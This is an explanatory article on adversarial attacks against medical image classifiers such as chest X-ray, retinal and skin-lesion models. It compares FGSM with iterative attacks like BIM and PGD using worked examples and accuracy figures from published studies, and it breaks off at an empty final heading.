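# Adversarial examples in medical imaging, and why iterative attacks matter for robustness

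## What is an adversarial example in a medical image?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In medical imaging, the input is usually an image, such as a chest X-ray, a retinal photograph or a microscope slide, and the model is a classifier, which assigns the image to one of several diagnostic categories. The alteration, called a perturbation, is a pattern of small changes to the pixel values. A radiologist may see no difference between the original and the altered copy, even though the classifier's output changes from "collapsed lung" to "no finding".

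Altering an input to make a classifier err is older than modern image recognition. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, trace the practice to e-mail spammers, who added innocent words or changed spellings to get past filters. The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found that barely visible perturbations could change the output of image-recognition networks, and that many of the altered images also caused errors in networks trained separately. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation for these errors and a fast way to produce such images.

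Medical studies followed in 2018. Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues attacked models for skin lesions and brain scans in *Generalizability vs. Robustness* (2018), which they describe as the first paper on the subject in medical image computing. Finlayson and colleagues released their work on X-rays, retinal photographs and skin images the same month. That summer, Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh tested ten attacks on chest X-ray models in *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018).

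### From radiograph to probability

The example used below is a classifier from *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019). It was trained to distinguish chest X-rays that show a pneumothorax (air around the lung, which makes the lung collapse) from X-rays with no finding. The images came from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays with labels for 14 diseases. Ma and colleagues started with a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, that had already been trained on everyday photographs. They replaced its last layers and trained it further on the X-rays.

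A computer stores a radiograph as a grid of brightness values. In an 8-bit file, each value is a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Ma and colleagues cropped every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 50,176 positions, and rescaled the values to run from −1 to 1. The network's input has three colour channels, and a grey image can be copied into all three.

The network multiplies, adds and transforms these numbers layer by layer. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine the result. At the end stands one score for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

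p(class k) = exp(score of k) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all classes

Suppose the score for pneumothorax is 1.2 and the score for "no finding" is −0.3. Their exponentials are 3.32 and 0.74, so the model assigns pneumothorax a probability of 82% and outputs that diagnosis.

The loss is a single number that measures how wrong this answer is. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. If the patient does have a pneumothorax, the loss here is −ln 0.82, or about 0.2. If the model had given the correct class only 10%, the loss would be about 2.3. With two classes, the model's answer is wrong when the loss is above ln 2, about 0.69, because the correct class then has less than half the probability.

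During training, the backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which measures how fast the loss would change if each weight changed a little. The training program then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) points out that backpropagation also gives the derivative with respect to the input. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses this derivative, called the input gradient, to find how the loss would change with each pixel. Brightening a pixel slightly raises the loss if its gradient is positive, and darkening it does so if the gradient is negative.

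### The attacker's problem

Write x for the original image, y for its correct label, h for the model and δ for the perturbation. The attacker wants to

maximise loss(h(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to any single pixel, which is a limit on the L∞ norm of the perturbation. The attacker may change all 50,176 pixels at once, as long as each changes by no more than ε and stays within the valid brightness range.

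Szegedy and colleagues had instead fixed the wrong label they wanted and looked for the smallest perturbation that would produce it, measuring size by the sum of squared pixel changes. This gives a distance for each image, which Xu and colleagues define as the model's robustness at that image. Most medical papers use the fixed-budget version, which gives an error rate at a stated ε and is easier to compare across models. Neither version is easy to solve exactly for a deep network, so practical attacks search for approximate solutions, some much more effectively than others.

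A tiny budget can be enough because many small changes add up. Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with a linear model. Suppose an X-ray classifier computes the gap between the two class scores as a weighted sum of 50,176 grey values on a scale from 0 to 1, with every weight either +0.01 or −0.01. With ε = 1/255, the attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight and brightens each pixel that has a negative one. Each change moves the gap by only 0.00004, but all of them move it in the same direction, for a total of 1.97. In the example above, the gap of 1.5 in favour of pneumothorax would become about −0.47, and the probability of pneumothorax would drop from 82% to 39%.

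Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. Their typical total grows with the square root of the number of pixels, which is 224 here, and comes to roughly 0.009. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common designs behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in much the same way.

### What ε means in grey levels

An 8-bit image has 256 grey levels, numbered 0 to 255, so a budget ε of 1/255 of the range is one level. In a 12-bit scan, which has 4,096 levels, the same fraction is about 16 levels. Much of the research uses 8-bit copies of images that hospitals record more finely. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026), for instance, uses ChestX-ray14 in its native 8 bits and converts 16-bit X-rays from another source to 8 bits by rescaling the intensities within a display window (the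 band of raw values that a viewer spreads from black to white). The choice of window also affects how many raw levels ε covers. If the window spans 1,024 levels of a 12-bit scan, one level of the 8-bit copy corresponds to about four raw levels instead of 16.

Budgets can also be smaller than one level, because the model computes with decimals. Ma and colleagues tested values of ε down to 0.2/255. Saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file erases a perturbation that small, because rounding to whole levels removes any change of less than half a level.

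Researchers try to set ε low enough that a person cannot see the perturbation, but they disagree on where that limit lies. *Robust and Interpretable COVID-19 Diagnosis on Chest X-ray Images using Adversarial Training* (2023) follows an earlier paper in treating 0.02 as the highest value that is generally imperceptible. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, uses a lower ε for grey tissue images than for its other datasets, so that the perturbation stays invisible and does not change the true label. A single threshold is at best a rough guide in radiology, because a radiologist can narrow the display window to make faint differences stand out.

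Comparing ε between papers also requires checking the pixel scale. One grey level is 0.0039 on a scale from 0 to 1 but 0.0078 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the same ε can allow twice as much change in one paper as in another. *Robustifying deep networks for image segmentation* (2019), a study of models that outline tumours, instead bases ε on the maximum intensity of the image.

| Work | ε as printed | Pixel scale | Grey levels on an 8-bit image |
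|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues | 0.007 | the network's own input scale | 1 |
| Ma and colleagues | 1/255 | inputs run from −1 to 1 | 1, or ½ if ε applies to the rescaled input |
| Finlayson and colleagues | 0.02 | not stated | about 5 on a 0-to-1 scale, 2.5 on a −1-to-1 scale |
| *SORA* | 3/255 (tissue), 8/255 (other datasets) | fractions of 255 | 3 and 8 |
| *Robustifying deep networks for image segmentation* | 0.05 | share of maximum intensity | about 13 if the maximum is 255 |

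Anyone comparing two papers should convert both budgets to grey levels first. If a paper doesn't state the scale, its budget is uncertain by a factor of two.

### Noise, scanner differences and fabricated images

Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial perturbations with random noise on images of handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation equal to the whole range from black to white made the digits hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial perturbations about one-sixteenth as large, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced accuracy to 0%.

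Paschali and colleagues made a fairer comparison on skin images by matching the noise to the adversarial perturbations on a standard measure of image similarity. One network, InceptionV4, classified 81% of clean images correctly, 76% of noisy ones and 63% of adversarial ones, averaged over several attacks. The contrast was weaker for MobileNet, a much smaller network, whose accuracy fell from 80% to 65% with noise and to 56% under the attacks. Because noise alone can make a fragile model fail, a drop in accuracy is evidence of an adversarial effect only when it is compared with the drop caused by a similar amount of noise.

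A new scanner or exposure setting changes every image, often by far more than a few grey levels, but these changes aren't adversarial because nobody chose them to raise the model's loss. They can still affect robustness to adversarial examples. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation of a given kind and size will change a model's output. *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022) found that only part of this guarantee carried over when a medical model was moved to a hospital absent from its training data.

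A fabricated image differs from an adversarial example in its clinical content. If a forger paints a tumour into a scan or submits another patient's X-ray, a careful radiologist would also report the false finding, so a classifier that reports it is classifying the image correctly. An adversarial perturbation doesn't change the correct answer. Finlayson and colleagues add that X-rays and retinal images are nearly as individual as fingerprints, so software could detect a swapped image by comparing it with the patient's earlier ones. That check would not catch a perturbation, which can leave the identifying anatomy intact.

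### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute the input gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the parameters or gradients. They can instead send the model many slightly different images and infer from its outputs which changes help. They can also build the perturbation on a surrogate, a substitute model they control, and hope the perturbation transfers, meaning that it also causes an error in the target model.

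Papers use "black-box" for attacks of widely varying difficulty. In *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024) reserve the term for attackers who can query the target a limited number of times. They use "no-box" for attackers who cannot query it at all and must rely on transfer, and "grey-box" for those who have full access while training a program that generates perturbations but need no access afterwards. Finlayson and colleagues, by contrast, called their attack black-box when the surrogate was a separately trained model with the same architecture as the target. The attack would be harder for an outsider who had to guess the architecture.

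An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the loss for the chosen label instead of raising the loss for the correct one. For the pneumothorax classifier, the two attacks are equivalent because there is only one wrong answer. With 14 possible diseases they differ, and an attacker who wants an insurer to pay for a specific procedure would need a targeted attack.

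All of these attacks leave the trained model unchanged. Tampering with the training data so that the model learns something false is a separate threat called poisoning.

### How to score a model under attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the same share after a named attack at a stated budget. The attack success rate is usually the share of correctly classified images that the model misclassifies after the attack. Suppose a model classifies 940 of 1,000 X-rays correctly and an attack leaves 141 of those correct. Clean accuracy is 94%, robust accuracy is 14.1%, and the attack success rate is 799 out of 940, or 85%. Some papers divide by all the images instead, which gives a different figure.

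Accuracy can make a medical model look better than it is, because healthy cases often far outnumber diseased ones. If 94 of every 100 X-rays show no pneumothorax, a program that always answers "no finding" is 94% accurate but useless. Many studies therefore also report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Two models with similar accuracy can have very different AUCs. The pneumothorax classifier of Ma and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 93.99% but an AUC of only 0.61. Finlayson and colleagues trained the same type of network for the same task on the same collection, though with a different division into training and test images, and reported an accuracy of 94.9%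 and an AUC of 0.94.

An attack can reduce the AUC below 0.5, and even to zero, by perturbing images to lower the disease scores of sick patients and raise those of healthy patients. The AUC is zero when every sick patient scores lower than every healthy one.

Measured robust accuracy, unlike clean accuracy, depends on how well the attack searches for harmful perturbations. If an attack leaves 60% of images correctly classified, it failed to find a harmful perturbation for those images, but one may still exist within the same budget. Accuracy under the worst permitted perturbation is therefore at most 60%.

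## Why do many small steps find a stronger perturbation than one large step?

The input gradient gives the slope of the loss only at the image where the attacker computes it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes it once, at the original image, and moves every pixel by the full budget. An iterative attack repeatedly moves a short way, computes the gradient again at the new image and adjusts its direction. Both attacks end in the same place if the slope is the same everywhere within the budget, but if it changes, FGSM can move pixels the wrong way and miss a harmful perturbation that an iterative attack would find.

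### The best step when the loss is linear

Write g for the input gradient at the original image x, with one entry gᵢ for each pixel. If the loss is linear, a perturbation δ changes it by exactly

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Each pixel contributes its own term and has its own limit, so the attacker maximises the sum by moving every pixel the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. This is the formula that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced as FGSM:

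adversarial image = x + ε · sign(g)

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0. The loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values |gᵢ|, the largest increase possible within the budget. Each pixel can change by up to ε regardless of the others, so a pixel with a weak effect moves as far as one with a strong effect. One run of backpropagation gives all the signs. A targeted attack uses the same formula with the chosen label and a minus sign, which Xu and colleagues describe as one step of gradient descent.

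FGSM is also exact for some nonlinear losses. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of pixel values into a probability, and its loss always rises as that sum moves towards the wrong class. The perturbation that moves the sum furthest therefore raises the loss most. FGSM finds it in one step, so more steps cannot raise the loss further. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean digits and 99% of the digits they perturbed with FGSM, at a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

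### Two pixels and a curved loss

A small invented example shows how FGSM fails when the loss curves. Suppose an image has two pixels, and u and v are the changes that the attacker makes to them. Each change must lie between −1 and 1, so the budget is 1. The loss, measured from its value at the original image, is

L(u, v) = u + 0.2v − uv

and the model's diagnosis flips when L rises above 1. The first two terms are linear. The product uv makes the effect of each pixel depend on the other: the slope for the first pixel is 1 − v, and the slope for the second is 0.2 − u.

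At the original image, where u and v are both 0, the slopes are 1 and 0.2. Both are positive, so FGSM raises both pixels by the full budget, to (1, 1). Extending the initial slopes to that point gives an estimated loss of 1.2, which would flip the diagnosis. The true loss there is 1 + 0.2 − 1 = 0.2, so the attack fails. A shorter step in the same direction would fail too, because raising both pixels by t gives a loss of 1.2t − t², which peaks at 0.36 when t is 0.6.

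Now let the attacker take steps of 0.25 and recompute the slopes after each one.

| Step | Position (u, v) | Slopes at that position | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 1 and 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.75 and −0.05 | 0.24 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | 1 and −0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | (0.75, −0.25) | 1.25 and −0.55 | 0.89 |
| 4 | (1, −0.5) | 1.5 and −0.8 | 1.4 |
| 5 | (1, −0.75) | 1.75 and −0.8 | 1.6 |
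| 6 | (1, −1) | 2 and −0.8 | 1.8 |

The first step moves the second pixel up, as FGSM does. After that step u is above 0.2, so the slope for the second pixel is negative and the second step moves that pixel back down. The diagnosis flips at the fourth step. After that, the first pixel stays at its limit while the second keeps falling until it reaches its own, at (1, −1). The loss there is 1.8, the highest within the budget. Because L is linear in each pixel taken alone, its maximum must lie at a corner of the permitted square, and the other three corners give 0.2, 0.2 and −2.2.

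### Where the curvature comes from in a network

Many image networks, including ResNet-50, contain units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. As long as no unit switches on or off, each class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. When a changed pixel switches a unit, the weights change, and some pixels that used to raise the loss may begin to lower it. Max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several values, add similar switches. The network is therefore made up of linear pieces, though the softmax function and the logarithm in the loss add some smooth curvature. FGSM takes the weights from the piece that contains the original image and applies them all the way to the edge of the budget.

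*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested how closely networks follow a linear approximation by finding their linear pieces along straight lines through an image. The original image and its FGSM copy lay on different pieces, and the line between them crossed significantly more pieces than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples. The count of pieces doesn't fully support that conclusion, since a line can cross many boundaries with only a slight change of slope at each. But the count does show that FGSM can't be treated as an exact solution for a deep network.

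Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) give more direct evidence in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Some of the harmful perturbations their iterative attack found pointed against the gradient at the original image, so they would have lowered the loss if it were linear. The researchers also found that the perturbations aligned less with the initial gradient as the allowed perturbation size grew.

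Training can increase the curvature of the loss. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, trained a network on FGSM examples of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Early in training, FGSM raised the loss about as much as an iterative attack with the same budget of 8/255. Late in training, FGSM raised it much less, because the loss had developed a sharp bend close to the training images. A longer FGSM step no longer reliably gave a higher loss, as with 1.2t − t² in the two-pixel example.

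Vivek and Babu consider it valid to assume that a large FGSM step raises the loss of a normally trained network. An earlier test casts some doubt on this. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked Inception v3, a normally trained network, on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. With a budget of only two grey levels, FGSM halved the share of images that the network classified correctly. Increasing the budget to 32 levels, which made the step sixteen times as long in the same direction, made almost no further difference. Their iterative attack reduced accuracy more than FGSM did at every budget below 48 levels. They measured accuracy and not loss, so the test doesn't refute Vivek and Babu outright, but it suggests that the first gradient is a good guide only for small steps, even in a normally trained network.

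### The basic iterative method and projected gradient descent

The iterative attack in that test was the basic iterative method (BIM), which Kurakin and colleagues introduced as a simple extension of FGSM. It starts at the original image, x₀ = x, and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ))

Here gₜ is the input gradient at the current image xₜ, and α is the step size, the amount each pixel moves in one step. After each step, the clip function sets any pixel that is more than ε from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 255, to the nearest permitted value.

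Kurakin and colleagues also used a targeted version, because an untargeted attack on ImageNet can end in a trivial error, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. They chose each step to raise the probability of the class with the lowest predicted probability for the original image. This version made the network misclassify most images even at fairly small budgets.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, uses the same update:

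xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ))

The symbol Π stands for projection, which returns a point outside the permitted set to the nearest point inside it. When the budget limits each pixel separately, projection is the same as clipping. The "descent" in PGD's name refers to descending the negative of the loss, which is the same as climbing the loss. In practice, PGD differs from BIM in its random start, where the attacker sets each pixel to a random value within ε of the original before taking the first step. With restarts, the attacker repeats the whole attack from several random starts, and an image counts as correct only if the model classifies the result correctly every time.

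The two-pixel example also shows why restarts help. Suppose the random start is (−0.5, 0.5). Both slopes are positive there, so steps of 0.25 lead through (−0.25, 0.75) to (0, 1). There, the slope for the first pixel is zero, and the second pixel has a positive slope but is already at its limit. The attack stops with a loss of 0.2, although a loss of 1.8 is possible within the budget. A second start at (0.5, −0.5) reaches the maximum in two steps. With steps of 0.25, about 14% of random starts get stuck on the edge where v is 1, and the chance that three independent starts all get stuck there is about 0.3%.

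Smaller steps follow the slope of the loss more closely but need more gradient computations to cover the same distance. Suppose the loss is highest when a certain pixel has moved by a tenth of the budget ε. Steps of size ε would move that pixel back and forth past its best value, while steps of ε/10 could land on it.

Attacks with the same name can differ in these details. Li, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Perturbation-Adaptive Adversarial Training on Medical Image Classification*, define PGD as starting at the original image, with no random shift. Vivek and Babu describe a random start, but their formula limits the shift to the size of one step. To compare two PGD results, a reader needs to know the budget, the number of steps, the step size, the kind of start and the number of restarts.

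### Why the steps must add up to more than the budget

If the budget ε is divided evenly, for instance into 40 steps of ε/40, a pixel can reach its limit only by moving in the same direction at every step. A pixel that first moves a distance d in the wrong direction must travel d back and then another ε to reach the opposite limit. That takes ε + 2d in total, but the steps add up to only ε.

With 40 steps of 1/40 in the two-pixel example, the second pixel rises to 0.2, stays there for one step because its slope is exactly zero, and then falls for the remaining 31 steps. The attack ends at (1, −0.575) with a loss of 1.46, which is enough to flip the diagnosis but would not be if the threshold were 1.5. With 20 steps of 1/10, each pixel can move a total distance of twice the budget. The second pixel again rises to 0.2 and pauses, but then has enough steps left to reach −1. The attack reaches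 the maximum loss of 1.8 on its fifteenth step.

A random start can increase the distance a pixel needs to travel, up to 2ε if it begins at one limit and should end at the other. Published attacks differ widely in how much travel they allow. The PGD attacks in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), recorded step by step on small networks that classify pictures of clothing, are among those that allow the most.

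| Attack | Steps × step size | Budget | Total travel ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, BIM | 40 × ε/40 | ε | 1 |
| Kurakin and colleagues, BIM | 20 × 1 grey level | 16 grey levels | 1.25 |
| Mądry and colleagues, PGD on handwritten digits | 40 × 0.01 | 0.3 | 1.33 |
| Mądry and colleagues, PGD for training on CIFAR-10 | 7 × 2 grey levels | 8 grey levels | 1.75 |
| Ma and colleagues, PGD | 20 × ε/10 | ε | 2 |
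| Mądry and colleagues, hardest PGD test on CIFAR-10 | 20 × 2 grey levels | 8 grey levels | 5 |
| Durgule, PGD | 20 × ε/4 | ε | 5 |

Kurakin and colleagues set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, a rule of thumb meant to let the attack reach the edge of the budget with a manageable amount of computation. For a budget of 48 grey levels the rule gives 52 steps, so a pixel can take only two steps in the wrong direction and still reach the edge. This may partly explain why BIM stopped improving at about that budget in their ImageNet test.

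The comparison by Ma and colleagues shows that the number of steps alone is a poor guide to an attack's strength. Their BIM takes twice as many steps as their PGD but covers half the distance. At a budget of 0.3/255, BIM left 1.60% of chest X-rays correctly classified, compared with 0.56% for PGD. Their PGD also used a random start, so the greater distance may not explain the whole difference.

### Momentum and the Carlini-Wagner loss

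*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) adds a memory of earlier gradients to the iterative attack. The attacker keeps a running total p, which starts at zero, and at each step computes

pₜ₊₁ = μ · pₜ + gₜ ÷ (sum of the absolute values of gₜ)

The pixels then move by α · sign(pₜ₊₁) instead of α · sign(gₜ). The division gives every step's gradient the same weight, however steep the loss is at that point, and μ determines how much of the earlier gradients carries over. If a pixel's gradient changes sign at every step, the opposing entries largely cancel and the pixel follows the longer trend. In the paper, momentum is meant to steady the direction of the attack and carry it past poor local maxima, where the loss is higher than at any nearby point but lower than at some other point within the budget. Momentum can also delay a necessary change of direction. In the two-pixel example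 with μ = 1 and steps of 0.25, the second pixel rises for two steps instead of one, and the diagnosis flips at the fifth step instead of the fourth.

The Carlini-Wagner loss changes what the attack tries to optimise. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidate functions in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), originally for an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation. Ma and colleagues used one of these functions with a fixed budget by minimising it with PGD steps:

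f(x) = the larger of (score of the correct class − highest score of any other class) and −κ

The function is positive while the model is right and negative once another class leads, and it stops decreasing when that lead reaches κ. It uses the raw class scores because cross-entropy becomes almost flat when a model is very confident. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the gradient of the score gap multiplied by the probability of the wrong class. If the correct class leads by 20, that probability is about two billionths, and rounding can distort or erase the gradient. Using the score gap directly avoids this multiplication. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) measured the effect with the original Carlini-Wagner attack on two small CIFAR-10 networks. The attack succeeded on every image when it used raw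 scores. When it used probabilities or cross-entropy, its success rate fell to 88.62% on one network and 93.41% on the other.

For a two-class model such as the pneumothorax classifier, the cross-entropy and Carlini-Wagner losses give the same gradient signs apart from rounding, so PGD moves the pixels in the same directions with either loss until the cap at −κ takes effect. With more classes, cross-entropy pushes the image towards all the wrong classes at once, in proportion to their probabilities, while the Carlini-Wagner loss pushes it only towards the wrong class with the highest score.

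### When more steps add little

When the budget is small enough, FGSM is already close to the best attack. The linear part of the change in loss grows in proportion to ε, while the part due to curvature grows roughly with ε², so curvature matters less as the budget shrinks. In the two-pixel example, FGSM reaches a loss of 1.2ε − ε², while the corner where the second pixel is lowered instead gives 0.8ε + ε². FGSM has the higher loss for every budget below 0.2, so iteration could add nothing there. Mądry and colleagues found that in real networks, too, the loss was often linear enough at small budgets for FGSM and PGD to find similar images. How small the budget must be depends on the network, so a single step may not be enough even at a budget of one grey level.

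Iteration also can't reduce accuracy much further when a single step already makes the model misclassify most images. Mądry and colleagues' normally trained network classified 99.2% of handwritten digits correctly, and FGSM with a budget of 0.3 reduced this to 6.4%. An iterative attack could lower accuracy by at most another 6.4 percentage points, even if it raised the loss much more.

Against a more robust network, extra steps still strengthen the attack, but each one helps less than the last. Mądry and colleagues trained a second network on PGD examples of the same digits and then tested it with increasingly strong attacks.

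| Attack at ε = 0.3 | Gradient computations per image | Digits still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps from each of 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps from each of 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The first gradient computation lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, the next 39 by another 2.4, and the next 1,960 by another 3.9. On CIFAR-10, a network trained in the same way had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

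Later steps add less because the early ones make the easiest gains. Early steps move pixels whose gradients have a stable sign, and many of these soon reach the perturbation limit. Later steps can only adjust the remaining pixels or reverse earlier mistakes. In 20 runs of PGD from random starts, Mądry and colleagues found that the loss levelled off after a small number of steps. When Li and colleagues attacked undefended skin-lesion networks with PGD, accuracy was 12.00% after 20 steps and 11.60% after 50.

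A level loss curve means that the search has settled, but it may have settled before finding the strongest perturbation. The attack that got stuck at (0, 1) in the two-pixel example would produce a level curve at a loss of 0.2. Durgule recorded the path of the attack for 3,000 correctly classified images per network and found that the loss levelled off before the last of the 20 steps. But the average loss curves were similar even for networks with substantially different robust accuracy. The step at which each image was first misclassified separated the networks more clearly.

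Every step requires one gradient computation, which means running the network forwards to get the loss and backwards to get the gradient. Even 2,000 of these are little work for an attacker with a single X-ray, but a tester has to repeat them for a whole test set. Ma and colleagues' pneumothorax test set had 8,383 images. For a set of this size, FGSM needs 8,383 gradient computations, a 20-step attack needs 167,660, and 20 restarts of 100 steps need almost 17 million. A tester can do fewer computations by dropping each image as soon as the model misclassifies it and running the remaining steps only on the others.

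### What "strongest first-order attack" means

Ma and colleagues write that researchers normally regard PGD as the strongest first-order attack. A first-order attack uses only the input gradient, without computing curvature or searching by other means, such as comparing the outputs for many images. The description goes back to Mądry and colleagues, who called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary and conjectured that other first-order attacks would not find significantly higher losses.

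"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports experiments that started projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random points around each of several images of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The attack ended at many different local maxima, which lay about as far apart as random points within the perturbation budget, yet their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. Networks trained against PGD also withstood other gradient attacks. On the handwritten digits, for example, accuracy was 94.0% under a 40-step attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss and 93.2% under ordinary PGD.

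Mądry and colleagues stated that their experiments did not rule out isolated maxima with much higher loss, but that such maxima seemed hard to find with first-order methods. Later papers sometimes present the conjecture as an established result. *Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients* (2020) says that PGD "is shown to be" the universal first-order adversary and that a network trained with it is robust to any first-order attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) attributes to Mądry and colleagues the stronger claim that PGD can find the worst-case perturbation.

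Even 100,000 random starts cover very little of the space around an image. For a grey image with 50,176 pixels, a region that spans half the permitted range in every pixel makes up 1/2^50,176 of the total volume. No realistic number of random starts would land in it, so the attack can reach it only if the gradients lead there from outside. Exhaustive search is also impractical. With two pixels, an attacker can find the maximum at (1, −1) without any gradient by checking all four corners of the permitted square, but the X-ray has 2^50,176 corners, a number with more than 15,000 digits.

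The conjecture also compares first-order attacks only with one another. If a network's gradients are misleading, every attack that follows them may fail, so testers add methods such as AutoAttack, a set of complementary attacks. A strong white-box attack is also not necessarily strong against a different model. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) found that perturbations from multi-step attacks transferred somewhat less well than those from single-step attacks.

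## How far does diagnostic accuracy fall, and how much does iteration add?

Iterative white-box attacks can make an undefended medical classifier wrong on almost every image, sometimes by changing each pixel by one grey level or less. FGSM, which computes the gradient only once, occasionally causes nearly as many errors, and in those cases extra steps add little. In published comparisons at equal perturbation budgets, the advantage of iteration ranges from nothing to about 30 percentage points.

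### A budget of 1/255 on three kinds of image

Ma and colleagues made the clearest early comparison. Besides the pneumothorax classifier, they trained one ResNet-50 to detect moderate or worse diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes) and another to detect melanoma in magnified skin photographs. They ran four untargeted white-box attacks on 10,644 retinal photographs, 8,383 chest X-rays and 533 skin images. With ε = 1/255, accuracy fell as follows.

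| Attack | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.03% | 93.99% | 87.62% |
| FGSM | 1.15% | 1.90% | 29.98% |
| BIM, 40 steps | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.21% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.43% |
| PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss, 20 steps | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.21% |

FGSM cut accuracy to below 2% on the retinal photographs and X-rays, which left other attacks little room to lower it further. On the skin images, the model still classified almost a third correctly after FGSM, but PGD reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

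The skin percentages under attack appear to be based only on the 467 of 533 images that the model had classified correctly beforehand. Out of 467, 29.98% is 140 images, 0.43% is two and 0.21% is one, whereas no whole number of images out of 533 gives these percentages. Over the full test set, accuracy under FGSM would be about 26%. The PGD and BIM results on skin differ by only one image, which is not evidence that either attack is stronger.

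### A smaller budget leaves more for iteration to do

When Ma and colleagues reduced the perturbation budget to 0.3/255, accuracy on the chest X-rays was 16.26% under FGSM and 0.56% under PGD. They repeated the test on a three-class model, which added lung masses, and a four-class model, which also added nodules.

| Attack at ε = 0.3/255 | Two classes | Three classes | Four classes |
|---|---|---|---|
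| None | 93.99% | 90.01% | 84.26% |
| FGSM | 16.26% | 10.07% | 3.01% |
| BIM, 40 steps | 1.60% | 0.72% | 0.19% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.56% | 0.30% | 0.08% |
| PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss, 20 steps | 0.49% | 1.84% | 0.17% |

Iteration lowers the two-class model's accuracy by a further 15.7 percentage points at this budget, but by only 1.9 at 1/255. It makes the most difference when a single step has not already caused accuracy to collapse. A comparison run only at a large budget can therefore make FGSM and PGD look equally strong, because both have pushed accuracy as low as it can go.

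PGD's extra steps were similarly effective in all three models, leaving about 97% fewer correct answers than FGSM did. The accuracy gap between the two attacks shrank from 15.7 percentage points with two classes to 2.9 with four because FGSM left fewer correctly classified images for the extra steps to attack.

Ma and colleagues conclude that models with more classes are more vulnerable. This is unsurprising, because an untargeted attack on a four-class model can succeed by producing any of three wrong answers. Some of those errors may also matter less to a patient. Radiologists distinguish a nodule from a mass mainly by size, and confusing the two is less serious than reporting a clear lung when either is present.

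The Carlini-Wagner loss gave almost the same result as ordinary PGD on the two-class model, as expected when both losses produce the same gradient signs. With three classes, the model gave six times as many correct answers under the Carlini-Wagner loss as under ordinary PGD. Neither loss produced the stronger attack on every model, which is a reason to test with both.

### Reversed answers

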